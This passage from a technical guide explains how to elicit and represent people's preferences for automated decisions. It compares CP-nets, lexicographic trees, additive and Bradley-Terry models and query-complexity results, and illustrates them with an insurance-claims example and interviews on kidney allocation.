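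Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers, and it recovered eight pairs of weights to within 0.01. They also extended it to ratings that divide one weighted sum by another. In one test of this extension on real data, the weights in the numerator were 0.8 and 0.2, but the method returned 0.23 and 0.77. The recovered rating was still roughly proportional to the true one on the classifiers used for the check, so it would rank them similarly. An insurer should therefore not present such weights as what the person values. Hiranandani's (2021) thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, adds ratings that treat errors in different social groups separately, which relaxes the assumption about who suffers them. It also reports a preliminary study with real users on cancer diagnosis.

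Metric elicitation does not need a CP-net, because more correct decisions of either kind are always better and the only unknown is how many of one kind are worth one of the other. It also cannot cover Decider, Time or Reasons, because these attributes do not describe errors. An insurer could use metric elicitation to set the threshold for paying claims, and a CP-net to determine how the system handles a dispute.

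### Which attributes and which values

The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* show what a designer can miss by listing the attributes without consulting others. In 2024, the researchers asked 20 members of the American public who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant imagined advising a hospital committee and said which features of a patient should count and which should not. Each then chose between two patients three times. The descriptions gave six features: years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

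In the first comparison, the patients differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant, and each feature favoured a different patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone. The researchers chose them because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers to them. Participants in this study were also divided, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

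Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations of a feature. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a second child made no difference. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years. The boundaries between an attribute's values should therefore fall where people's judgements change. For the claims system, a designer could ask at what point a wait becomes too long before settling on "same day" and "within a week". The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some participants based their threshold on that figure, so different background information might have produced different thresholds.

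Participants also dropped some features before deciding. Most ignored working hours as irrelevant. Seven ignored or played down small differences in features they did consider relevant. One of them set aside a two-year difference in waiting time because the patients differed by five years in life expectancy. Some ignored a feature when both patients had passed a threshold, such as having any dependents at all. A CP-net can represent a threshold like this if the designer merges the values above it, but it cannot represent a rule that depends on the size of the difference between two patients. Each row of a preference table applies to any two outcomes with the same values for the parent features.

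Several participants gave a feature different importance in different contexts. Two said that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign of the dependents' age. The descriptions did not give the dependents' age, so the list lacked an attribute that their judgement depended on. Waiting time had a different problem, because some participants took it to mean urgency, others past suffering, and others a fair place in the queue. If one attribute stands for several things, a designer should try to describe those things directly. The policyholder's wish for a week's wait is similar, because it stands for her wish that the claims handler read her file.

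Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One said working hours should not matter, then noticed they were using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some decisions, and several wanted more information about the patients. People who have to guess at missing information may guess differently next time, which can make their answers unstable. So it makes sense to start with an open question about what matters, try a few comparisons, and then ask again what is missing before fixing the list of attributes.

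For hard choices, eight participants relied on one prominent feature and four gave each patient points. Many said that weighing the features best described what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Because the participants were 20 volunteers describing their own reasoning, these counts illustrate the variety of methods people use but can't be used to estimate how common each method is in the population.

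A CP-net would be a poor model for most of these judgements. People largely agree that more years of life gained is better, but disagree about how many years should outweigh a child. If people's preferences over each feature's values don't depend on the other features, a CP-net ranks one patient above another only when the first is at least as good in every feature. Participants decided such cases quickly anyway, and the network would leave the hard cases unranked.

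### Why no additive score fits the policyholder

In the claims example, by contrast, the preferred value of one attribute reverses when another attribute changes. The policyholder's preferences about Time already ruled out an additive score, and the same proof works for Reasons. The score would have to give f more points than b because she prefers Sqf to Sqb, but also give b more points than f because she prefers Pwb to Pwf.

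The proof uses only the order of the scores, so changing the scale or adding thresholds within a single attribute does not let an additive score represent a reversal. One genuine reversal rules out an additive score for a person. Even if the person shows no reversals, an additive score may still fail to reproduce their trade-offs.

An attribute's importance can change without its preferred direction reversing. If dependents matter a great deal for young patients and slightly for old ones, having more dependents is still never worse. An additive score then gives the right answer to every swap question about dependents, but it may misjudge choices in which dependents must be weighed against another attribute.

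### Scores with interaction terms

A score can represent the policyholder's preferences if the points for Time and Reasons depend on the decider. Statisticians call a model that sums a separate function of each attribute a generalised additive model, and the extra dependence an interaction term. These points work for her:

| | Person decides | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | 3 | 0 |
| Within a week | 1 | 0 |
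| Same day | 0 | 1 |
| Full reasons | 0 | 1 |
| Brief reasons | 1 | 0 |

Pwb scores 5, Pwf and Pqb score 4, Pqf scores 3, Sqf scores 2, Swf and Sqb score 1, and Swb scores 0. Every worsening flip lowers the total. If the policyholder minds a hasty answer from a person more than an overlong letter, the designer can raise the points for a week to 1.5, which puts Pwf above Pqb.

Such a score can therefore express everything in her tables and also how strongly she feels. It needs only five independent amounts, as many as her CP-net has rows, but an amount takes more work to elicit than an order. Her answers to swap questions show only which value she prefers. To learn how strongly she prefers it, the designer has to ask about trade-offs, such as Pwf against Pqb, or repeat the same questions many times and see how consistently she answers. The score also ranks or ties every pair of outcomes, including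 pairs she has no view about.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, derive models of this kind from assumptions about how people choose. They describe a person by the probability of choosing one option over another and propose five axioms:

1. The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
2. The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C.
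3. For any option, there is another that the person would choose it over with any given probability.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone.
5. The same holds for features outside a chosen set of "context" features, whose values may alter the effect of the others.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a score and that the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of functions, one for each feature. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets those functions change with the context. The policyholder's preferences fit this last form, with Decider as the context. The theorem does not strictly cover her case, because the third axiom requires every possible probability to occur and eight outcomes cannot produce them all. A designer can still fit a model of that form.

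Cousins and colleagues tested their models on choices between kidney patients, using answers from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They trained a separate model for each person on 70 percent of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also simulated 1,000 comparisons by each of five decision-makers who used thresholds and other shortcuts reported in the kidney interviews. The table gives the average percentage of test answers each model predicted correctly.

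| Model | Study one | Study two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (logistic regression) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90 | 90 | 89 |

For real people, the new model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the additive one, while accuracy varied by five or six points between participants. The larger gain for simulated people came from thresholds, since the researchers used no context features in that test. The results provide little evidence that conditional terms improve predictions of kidney decisions. The kidney interviews suggest that linear models misdescribe how people reason, but such models can still predict most of people's choices.

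The case for the new model rests more on what it reveals than on its accuracy. For one participant, it showed that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and that having one dependent rather than none mattered much more than having two rather than one. The additive model found neither pattern, though its accuracy for this person was 76 percent, against 78 for the new model. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust such models. They required each feature's effect to run in one direction. If a designer requires that direction to be the same in every context, the model cannot represent the policyholder's reversals.

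### Adding importance to a CP-net

Some models represent importance without using points. A TCP-net is a CP-net with extra statements about which of two attributes matters more, and these statements can depend on other attributes. The policyholder might say that timing matters more than reasons when a person decides. Pwf is then better than Pqb, because Pwf has the right timing and Pqb has only the right letter length. If she adds that reasons matter more when the system decides, Swf is better than Sqb. These two answers, together with the five rows, rank all eight outcomes.

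A TCP-net can record that one attribute matters more than another, but not how much more, and its statements about pairs of attributes don't settle whether one fault outweighs several. Suppose a claimant prefers a person, a week and brief reasons, each regardless of the others, and says that the decider matters more than the timing and also more than the reasons. The network still does not rank Pqf, which has the better decider, against Swb, which has both better timing and better reasons. The number of questions can also grow quickly. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and the designer may have to repeat a question about importance for each relevant context.

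A lexicographic preference tree avoids such gaps by putting the attributes in a strict order of importance. To compare two outcomes, a program starts with the most important attribute and decides by the first one in which they differ. The preferred values and the order of the remaining attributes can vary from branch to branch. Here is one tree for the policyholder:

```
                 Decider: P ≻ S
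                 /            \
                P              S
               /                \
        Time: w ≻ q        Reasons: f ≻ b
              |                  |
       Reasons: b ≻ f       Time: q ≻ w
```

This tree represents the same complete ranking as the TCP-net above. Each of the four complete rankings that fit her CP-net corresponds to a tree with Decider at the top, and the trees differ in whether Time or Reasons comes first in each branch. The designer again needs seven answers, provided that Decider comes first.

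The tree cannot represent compensation, in which several lesser advantages outweigh a greater one. The kidney interviews include reasoning both with and without compensation. One participant put years of life gained first and looked at dependents only if the years were close, which is nearly lexicographic. Another valued time on the waiting list but would override it for a patient with one year to live. The participants who added up points also allowed compensation.

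### Bradley-Terry models and what they recover

The models above treat each answer as settled. A Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistency by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, the person chooses A about 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88 percent. The formula does not determine how to compute the scores. It can represent the policyholder's reversals if the scores include the interaction terms above, but not if they are additive.

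It also needs many answers, about 100 to the same question to distinguish a 60 percent tendency from an even split. Few stakeholders would put up with this, so researchers usually share information between similar questions or pool different people's answers. A probability of 50 percent is also ambiguous, since a stakeholder may consider the outcomes equally good or find them too different to compare. No set of scores can represent a stakeholder who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

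In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data that do not follow it. They prove that with enough data, the fitted model approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the person's true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

In the claims example, suppose the policyholder chooses full reasons 90 percent of the time when the system decides and 10 percent of the time when a person does. A Bradley-Terry model with an additive score has to predict the same percentage in both cases. If the swap questions about Reasons are split evenly between the two deciders, the model predicts 50 percent. If three-quarters of them concern the system, it predicts 70 percent, which looks like a general preference for full reasons but results from the mix of questions.

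More answers do not correct such an error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that fitted a Bradley-Terry model and choices that did not. When they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 7 to 3 percentage points for the choices that fitted the model, but only from 10 to 7 for those that did not.

They also say that the model is guaranteed to fit well if the winning and losing options come from independent sources, and they advise suspicion when one option is an edited version of the other. The two outcomes in a swap question are related in this way, so the designer can't rely on that guarantee. The model may still fit, but she has to check the probabilities themselves. For example, if a person chooses A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, the model implies that they choose A over C 88 percent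 of the time.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, scores are easier to learn when the options differ clearly in quality and the comparisons connect them well. If every question about claims held the decider fixed, no answer would compare any of the four outcomes decided by a person with any of the four decided by the system, so the designer could not place the two groups on one scale. The researchers checked both properties on four large collections of preferences between written responses. The most accurate model was trained on data with the widest gaps in quality and fairly good connections, but those data were also from the same collection as the test questions.

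The next table compares the models. The question counts assume that the designer already knows the graph and that the policyholder answers reliably.

| Model | What it can express | What it cannot express | Questions for the claims example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | strength and trade-offs | reversals | does not fit |
| CP-net | reversals | strength and relative importance | 5 |
| TCP-net | reversals and which attribute matters more | how much more it matters | 7 |
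| Lexicographic tree | reversals and a complete ranking | lesser advantages that together outweigh a greater one | 7 |
| Score with interaction terms | reversals, strength and trade-offs | pairs left unranked | 5 to find the orders, and more to find the amounts |
| Bradley-Terry with interaction terms | the same, and how consistently she chooses | circles and unranked pairs | many repetitions of each |

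### The limits of standard CP-nets

*Making CP-Nets (More) Useful* (Allen, 2014) lists assumptions that kept CP-nets from wide use. Many studies allow only strict preferences, with no ties, and only two values for each attribute. They require complete tables and usually an acyclic graph, and they assume the designer knows every relevant attribute in advance. Most procedures for learning a network also don't allow for noise, meaning occasional wrong or inconsistent answers. Everyday preferences often violate these assumptions. Allen's example is a child who wants only toys in a favourite colour and is indifferent among the rest.

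Researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions. Allen built CP-nets that allow ties and attributes with many values, and used SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) to learn and reason with them. With ties, a designer could record the preferences of the kidney study participant who stopped caring about years of life gained once a patient had dependents. Ties between values of a parent attribute still need care because they can make a network contradictory.

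To handle incomplete preferences, Allen planned to let people say that they were indifferent or decline to answer. To handle noise, he relied on a learning procedure that always produces a network, even if it doesn't recover the original exactly. The procedure's resistance to inconsistent answers was still a conjecture in 2014. For cycles, he proposed merging the attributes, looking for a hidden attribute on which they all depend, or learning a network that contains the cycle. Looking for a hidden attribute is attractive in interviews, because the designer can ask the stakeholder what it might be.

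Noise also makes long chains of worsening flips less reliable. The policyholder's network implies that Pwf is better than Sqb only through a chain of three flips, each depending on a different row. If each row has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86 percent. For ten flips that depend on ten different rows, it is about 60 percent. Allen concluded that very long chains, even where they exist, are unlikely to reveal much about a real person's preferences.

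He also complained that few researchers had compared the learning procedures experimentally, partly because they lacked suitable data from people. His own experiments used randomly generated networks and simulated answers, so they cannot show whether people's preferences have the form of a CP-net.

### A short test

A designer can find out in a small pilot whether a CP-net is suitable:

1. **Look for reversals.** Ask a swap question, change one of the attributes held fixed, and ask it again. If no one's preference reverses, try an additive score first. If attributes only become more or less important, use a score with interaction terms.
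2. **Decide whether an order is enough.** A CP-net can pick the best available decision or show that one decision is worse than another. If the system has to weigh one fault against another, it needs statements about importance or a score.
3. **Count the parents.** An attribute with five two-valued parents already needs 32 rows. If people say that everything depends on everything else, look for a missing attribute that explains why, or use fewer attributes.
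4. **Check the values.** Each attribute should have a few distinct values, with boundaries where people's judgements change. If only the size of a difference matters, as it did for some kidney participants, a CP-net will misrepresent it.
5. **Test the attributes that seem to have no parent.** Compare their better value in the worst circumstances with their worse value in the same circumstances. For the policyholder, this is the comparison between Pqf and Sqf. If the worse value wins, the designer should redraw the graph before asking anything else.

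## Asking pairwise comparisons to build the network

Once the designer has chosen the attributes and decided to use a CP-net, the stakeholder has to supply the arrows and the rows. Filling in a row takes one swap question if the attribute has two values. Finding the arrows can take many more questions, so an interview's length depends mainly on how much the stakeholder can say about the arrows at the start. The procedures below assume that people answer every question reliably.

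### When the stakeholder can name the parents

The designer can begin by asking, for each attribute, whether the stakeholder's preference depends on anything else in the decision. Suppose the policyholder replies that her views on timing and on reasons depend on who decides, and that her view on who decides depends on nothing. This gives the graph, and five swap questions fill in the tables:

| Row | Question |
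|---|---|
| Decider | Pqf or Sqf? |
| Time, when a person decides | Pwf or Pqf? |
| Time, when the system decides | Swf or Sqf? |
| Reasons, when a person decides | Pwf or Pwb? |
| Reasons, when the system decides | Sqf or Sqb? |

The designer can freely choose the values of attributes that are not parents. For the second row, Pwb against Pqb would work as well as Pwf against Pqf, because she has said that Reasons doesn't affect her view on timing. For Decider, the table uses the combination most likely to show that she was wrong to name no parent.

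Attributes with more than two values need more questions per row, because each row is then a ranking of several values. If Time had four values, a sorting method would need at most five comparisons per row. Ten attributes with four values and at most one parent each have up to 37 rows, which would take up to 185 questions, so it is worth merging values that the stakeholder treats alike.

### Finding the parents by changing half the attributes

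When people can't say what their preferences depend on, the designer can ask the same swap question in two contexts, where a context is a set of values for all the other attributes. If the answer changes, at least one attribute that differs between the two contexts must be a parent of the swapped attribute.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, turn this idea into a procedure for trees, in which no attribute has more than one parent. For two-valued attributes, it works as follows:

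1. Choose an attribute and two opposite contexts, which differ in every other attribute.
2. Ask the swap question in both. If the answers agree, the attribute has no parent, and its table has one row.
3. If the answers differ, start from the first context and change half of the other attributes to their values in the second. Ask again.
4. If the answer is now the one from the second context, the parent is among the attributes just changed. Otherwise, it is among the rest. Keep halving the group until one attribute remains.

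Here is the procedure applied to the policyholder, who has not named any parents:

| Attribute | Held fixed | Her answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | q, f | P | |
| Decider | w, b | P | Same answer, so Decider has no parent |
| Time | P, f | w | |
| Time | S, b | q | The parent is Decider or Reasons |
| Time | P, b | w | Changing Reasons made no difference, so the parent is Decider |
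| Reasons | P, w | b | |
| Reasons | S, q | f | The parent is Decider or Time |
| Reasons | P, q | b | Changing Time made no difference, so the parent is Decider |

The eight answers determine all three tables and both arrows. There are 12 possible swap questions, so the procedure saves only four here. It saves far more with ten attributes, where repeatedly halving a group of nine candidates takes at most four questions.

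The saving depends on the assumption that no attribute has two parents. This assumption fails for the man dressing for the evening, whose choice of shirt depends on whether his jacket and trousers match. If the designer asks about the shirt with a black jacket and black trousers, and then with a white jacket and white trousers, the man answers "red" both times, and the procedure wrongly concludes that his choice of shirt depends on neither the jacket nor the trousers.

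### Allowing for several parents

To detect two parents acting together, the designer needs contexts in which every pair of the other attributes takes all four combinations of values. This takes fewer contexts than one might expect. Suppose the insurer adds a fourth attribute, Channel, with the values letter and email. Decider then has three possible parents and eight possible contexts, but four are enough:

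| Context | Time | Reasons | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same day | full | letter |
| 2 | a week | full | email |
| 3 | same day | brief | email |
| 4 | a week | brief | letter |

Any two columns contain all four combinations. If Decider can have at most two parents and the stakeholder prefers a person in all four contexts, Decider has no parents. If the answers differ, Alanazi and colleagues' second algorithm finds one parent by halving, as before. It then splits the answers into two groups by that parent's value. If the answers still vary within a group, there is another parent, and the algorithm searches again. It stops when every group is uniform or the attribute has reached the maximum number of parents.

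In the original claims example, each attribute has only two possible parents. To allow for both, the designer has to ask about each attribute in all four contexts, which takes 12 swap questions in the worst case. Alanazi and colleagues find that nine well-chosen answers are enough to identify a three-attribute network shaped like the policyholder's. Four questions about Time and four about Reasons show that both depend on Decider alone. An acyclic network can't also have an arrow from either one back to Decider, so one question is enough to fill in Decider's row.

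A designer should be wary of this last shortcut because it assumes the network is acyclic and skips three questions whose answers could show otherwise. A claimant who prefers Sqf to Pqf but otherwise answers like the policyholder has a cyclic network, and a designer who asks only about Pwb and Swb would miss the cycle. With three attributes, asking all 12 questions takes little effort.

### How many questions are needed

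Ten two-valued attributes give 5,120 possible swap questions, because each attribute can change in 512 contexts. A tree has at most 19 rows, one for the attribute at the top and two for each of the others. At ten seconds a question, 19 questions take about three minutes and 5,120 take over 14 hours.

Alanazi and colleagues prove that their tree procedure needs at most 2n + e log₂ n questions for n two-valued attributes and e arrows. The first term covers the two opening questions about each attribute, and the second covers the searches. If we round each search up to a whole number of questions, ten attributes and nine arrows need at most 20 + 9 × 4 = 56 questions, which take less than ten minutes.

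The researchers use the teaching dimension to judge whether a better procedure could exist. Suppose a teacher knows the stakeholder's network and wants to prove to someone else that it is the right one. The teaching dimension is the number of answers the teacher has to reveal for the hardest network in the class. An interviewer who doesn't know the network can't be sure of finding it with fewer. For trees of n two-valued attributes, the teaching dimension is 2n, because the teacher needs at least two answers per attribute to rule out a parent. With ten attributes, then, no method restricted to swap questions can guarantee finding the network in fewer than 20 questions.

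The table extends the comparison to networks with more parents. Its figures for two parents are based on six contexts, which are enough to cover every pair among nine attributes.

| Ten two-valued attributes | Most rows | Enough swap questions | No method can guarantee fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one parent each | 19 | 56 | 20 |
| At most two parents each | 35 | 128 | 60 |
| Any number of parents | 1,023 | 5,120 | 5,120 |

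The last row shows why a designer has to limit the number of parents. Without a limit, a person whose preferences are all unconditional is the hardest to learn about, because any unasked question might reveal the one exception, so the interviewer has to ask them all. Alanazi and colleagues suggest that when preferences seem to depend on many attributes at once, it may be better to aim for a simpler network that is approximately right than an exact one.

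These limits apply to swap questions. Alanazi and colleagues leave open whether comparing outcomes that differ in several attributes could reduce the number of questions. They use only swaps, partly because a program can quickly check a network against the answers and partly because they expect people to find swaps easier to answer. For example, a buyer may find it easier to choose between two laptops that differ in one feature than between two that each have a feature the other lacks.

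### Showing the stakeholder the whole network

In learning theory, a question that asks for one comparison is called a membership query, because it asks whether a pair of outcomes belongs to the person's preferences. An equivalence query presents a complete network and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the person has to supply a counterexample, a pair of outcomes that the network gets wrong.

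Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, combine the two kinds of query. Their algorithm for acyclic networks starts with an empty network and corrects it one counterexample at a time. With the policyholder, it might begin like this:

1. The designer shows her an empty network. She objects that she prefers Pwf to Pqf. The algorithm adds the row w ≻ q, with no condition, and stores Pwf as the case behind it.
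2. The designer shows her this one-row network. She objects that she prefers Sqb to Swb, which contradicts the row.
3. The two cases differ in Decider and Reasons, so one of these must be a parent of Time. The algorithm asks her to compare Pwb with Pqb. She prefers Pwb, so the parent is Decider.
4. The algorithm changes the row to "when a person decides, w ≻ q" and adds "when the system decides, q ≻ w".

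The procedure continues until the policyholder has no more objections. Every counterexample reveals a new row or a new arrow, so the procedure needs at most one equivalence query for each row and arrow, plus a final one. Each arrow also takes at most log₂ n comparisons, rounded up. Her network has five rows and two arrows, so the designer would show her at most eight networks and ask her for at most four comparisons.

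The method's great advantage is that irrelevant attributes add few questions. Suppose a customer cares about only three of a product's 1,000 attributes, with preferences shaped like the policyholder's. The algorithm still needs at most eight equivalence queries, and the number of comparisons rises only to 20. Alanazi and colleagues point out that comparisons alone cannot achieve this. The interviewer would have to ask about each attribute to establish that the customer has no preference about it, so 1,000 attributes would need at least 1,000 questions.

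Koriche and Zanuttini prove that equivalence queries alone are not enough either. Suppose there are 16 attributes and a claimant prefers a slow answer only when four particular attributes all have a certain value. The designer doesn't know which four of the other 15 matter, so there are 1,365 possible sets. Each time the designer proposes a set, the claimant can truthfully reply with a case in which those four have the right value, the rest do not, and she still prefers a fast answer. This rules out only the proposed set. As the number of attributes grows, the number of possibilities grows faster than any polynomial. A designer who can ask comparisons avoids this problem, because halving finds the parents one at a time.

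### Can people answer equivalence queries?

Alanazi and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect this of an online shop's users. To confirm that a network is correct, a person has to understand its tables and search for mistakes among all the comparisons it implies. They know of real uses of equivalence queries only where a program gives the answers, such as software that checks a guess about another program's behaviour. The policyholder would have to check five rows against 12 swap comparisons, which is perhaps manageable, but with ten attributes there would be 5,120 comparisons. If she says the network looks right, she may simply not have thought of a counterexample.

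Koriche and Zanuttini suggest obtaining counterexamples from users' behaviour rather than expecting users to read networks. In their example, a household robot picks an evening outfit for a busy scientist, who changes one item if she dislikes the combination. The outfit the robot picked and the one she leaves wearing form a swap, and she prefers the second. The next morning, the robot asks her a few comparison questions to find out why. In one case, two questions are enough to establish that her choice of shirt depends on the colour of her trousers.

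An insurer could do something similar with a form that proposes how to handle a dispute and lets the claimant change one setting. If she changes "within a week" to "same day", the insurer has a counterexample without showing her any tables. However, a claimant who accepts the proposal may not have read the form, so acceptance is weak evidence that the network is right.

Alanazi and colleagues also object that a shop's system tries to predict which product a customer will like best, whereas an equivalence query tests predictions about every pair of products. A network that ranks the other products wrongly can still recommend the right one for years without a counterexample appearing. Such errors matter less for a system that only has to find the best decision than for one that has to choose among second-best decisions when no claims handler is free.

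For trees, Koriche and Zanuttini also give an algorithm that accepts counterexamples in which the two options differ in several attributes. Suppose a traveller books the second flight on a list instead of the first, and the two differ in ticket class and departure time. The algorithm works out the table for each of these attributes, then for their parents, and so on up the tree. It uses at most four comparisons per relevant attribute, plus those needed to find each parent. Alanazi and colleagues' tree procedure reduces the four to two for people who always have a preference, and it needs no counterexamples.

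### How close the combined method is to the best possible

The teaching dimension limits methods that use only comparisons. For methods that also use equivalence queries, researchers use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which every pattern of answers is possible. The five questions that fill in the policyholder's rows have this property. Each of the 32 patterns of answers fits some tree, so the designer can't predict any one answer from the other four.

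For any method that uses both equivalence queries and comparisons, a general theorem puts the minimum number of queries at log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times the VC dimension. Alanazi and colleagues show that for acyclic networks of two-valued attributes, the VC dimension is at least the largest possible number of rows. Ten attributes with at most one parent each therefore need at least eight queries. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for acyclic networks needs at most 65, of which 29 are equivalence queries and 36 are comparisons.

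Koriche and Zanuttini calculated a lower bound on the VC dimension and concluded that their algorithm was nearly optimal. Alanazi and colleagues found that this bound is wrong unless attributes have far fewer parents than there are attributes. With the corrected figure, the algorithm's worst case exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most 0.585 times the VC dimension, plus e log₂ n. The algorithm is still nearly optimal in that the number of queries it needs grows at almost the slowest possible rate.

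### Comparing any two outcomes

In *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith drop the restriction to swaps, because the options in real choices often differ in several ways at once. They accept a network that predicts most of a person's comparisons, even if its arrows differ from those of the person's true network.

In the first of two phases, the program asks about each attribute on its own, as in "In general, do you prefer a guitar that is red or gold?" It records the answers as a network without arrows. In the second, it shows the user random pairs of complete outcomes, and she picks one from each pair or says that she can't choose.

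After each answer, the program tests whether a simple table could fit all the answers so far. It first tries a table with no parents, then one parent, then two, up to a fixed limit. For each candidate set of parents, it translates the answers into either-or conditions and quickly checks whether some table satisfies them all. Once a table has fit a set number of relevant comparisons, the program accepts it and moves on. If no set of parents works, it keeps the general answer from the first phase. The program therefore always produces an acyclic network.

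Guerin and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences came from random CP-nets with at most five parents per attribute. They compared the learned network with the original on pairs that the original could rank. The table gives average percentages over 30 trials for networks with as many arrows as attributes. In these trials, the program accepted a preference table after ten comparisons.

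| Attributes | Learned network agrees | Disagrees | Does not rank the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 77 | 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 65 | 2 | 33 |
| 12 | 65 | 2 | 34 |

The learned networks seldom ranked a pair wrongly, but the larger ones often left pairs unranked. This was partly because the researchers used a quick ordering test instead of a full search for chains, so a pair could count as unranked even when a chain connected it.

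Asking more questions sometimes reduced agreement. With 12 attributes, raising the threshold from ten comparisons per attribute to 20 lowered agreement from 65 percent to 42. Guerin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it predicts new cases worse. The best threshold was usually between eight and 14 comparisons per attribute. For ten attributes, it was nine, or up to 90 comparisons after the ten general questions, and agreement was 72 percent. Allowing too few parents also reduced agreement. For seven attributes in the densest networks, lowering the limit from five parents to four reduced agreement from 90 percent to 70.

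No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether stakeholders can compare outcomes that differ in six or eight ways. The simulated users answered the general questions by reporting whichever preference filled most rows of the relevant table, choosing at random if there was a tie. A person might not answer this way. For example, the policyholder's Time table is a tie, but her answer would probably depend on which decider she had in mind.

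For a claims system with few attributes, swap questions work better because the designer knows which row each answer applies to. Random pairs are more useful afterwards, for checking whether the finished network predicts choices between options that differ in several attributes.

### Learning from choices people have already made

Companies often have records of what their customers chose, and using them avoids the need for interviews. But the options often differed in several attributes, so the records don't show which difference mattered.

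This ambiguity also makes the computation hard. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou showed in 2009 (as summarised by Alanazi and colleagues) that checking whether a given acyclic network agrees with a list of choices is NP-hard, even if no attribute has more than two parents and the outcomes in each pair differ in at most two attributes. No efficient method can therefore learn such networks from arbitrary choices, unless NP-hard problems are easier than researchers believe.

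The same researchers found that a network can be learned efficiently from a class of comparisons they called transparent entailments. Koriche and Zanuttini note that a swap comparison always belongs to this class if the network is acyclic and has complete tables. Records of swaps are therefore much more useful than other records. A log of claimants who changed one setting on a form could be enough to build a network, while a log of their choices between packages might not be.

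Learning from records also gives a weaker guarantee than asking. The learned network is usually only required to be probably approximately correct, which means it has a high chance of making few errors on new pairs from the same source. The number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension and inversely proportional to the error allowed, so halving the error takes about twice as many examples. Alanazi and colleagues' procedures find the exact network because they choose which questions to ask.

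Pairwise preferences are also often impossible to observe because online users typically pick from a range of options, as Laing (2020) notes in *Conditional Preference Networks*. Her method instead scores candidate networks by how well they account for a history of such choices, and searches for one with a high score. In her experiments, the learned networks agreed closely with the true preferences and with later choices not used for learning.

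A history covers only the options people had. If the insurer has never offered a same-day decision by a person with full reasons, no record can show whether claimants prefer Pqf to Sqf, although much of the policyholder's ranking depends on that comparison. The insurer could use its records to guess the graph and then ask swap questions about the rows that the records leave uncertain.

### Using a language model to ask or answer

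Guesses can also come from a stakeholder's own description of what she wants. Suppose the policyholder writes: "I'd rather a person dealt with it, and he can take a week if he reads my file properly. If it's the computer, tell me straight away and tell me exactly why." A language model could turn this into draft tables and ask about anything missing. It could also answer comparisons as her proxy, based on the text.

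Her two sentences support four of the five rows but don't mention what reasons she wants from a person. A proxy might wrongly assume that she wants full reasons from a person too, and its answer would look no different from the ones based on her words. The designer should therefore have the program label each row as stated or inferred, and ask her about the inferred ones with swap questions. Here, she would answer one question to complete the tables and another, Pqf against Sqf, to test the row for Decider. That would save her four of the five row questions, or three if we count the test.

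A proxy can write a fluent summary and still be inaccurate. The designer can measure its accuracy by asking some stakeholders the same comparisons and counting how often their answers match the proxy's. The designer should count reversals separately. A proxy that always chose full reasons would agree with the policyholder whenever the system decides and disagree whenever a person does, so an average of 50 percent would hide that it had ignored the condition.

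### Wording the questions and putting them in order

Formally, a comparison is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Pwb better than Pqb?" If the answer is no, the person may prefer Pqb, like both equally or have no view. Alanazi and colleagues handle this by asking the question in both directions, which doubles the length of the interview. Guerin and colleagues use a simpler method, letting the person choose the first outcome, choose the second or say they are unable to choose. A designer who wants to distinguish "equally good" from "I can't compare them" needs a fourth answer.

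The question should also state everything that stays the same, as in "Suppose a person decides your claim and gives you brief reasons. Would you prefer an answer the same day or an answer within a week, or can you not choose?" With ten attributes, nine values stay fixed in each question. The designer can print them once above a series of questions and highlight any that change from one question to the next.

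The wording of a question can add information that isn't part of any attribute. If one question refers to "an experienced claims handler" and another to "a member of staff", the stakeholder may be comparing levels of experience as well as deciders. Each value should therefore have the same description throughout the interview. The order of the two options should vary, so that a habit of picking the first one isn't mistaken for a preference. The models that Cousins and colleagues derived assume that this order makes no difference, and a pilot can test this by showing each order to half the participants.

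It is hard to decide whether to ask the two opening questions about an attribute back to back. Doing so lets the stakeholder see exactly what has changed, but she may feel that she ought to change her answer. Putting other questions between them makes her less likely to notice the connection, but also more likely to overlook the new context.

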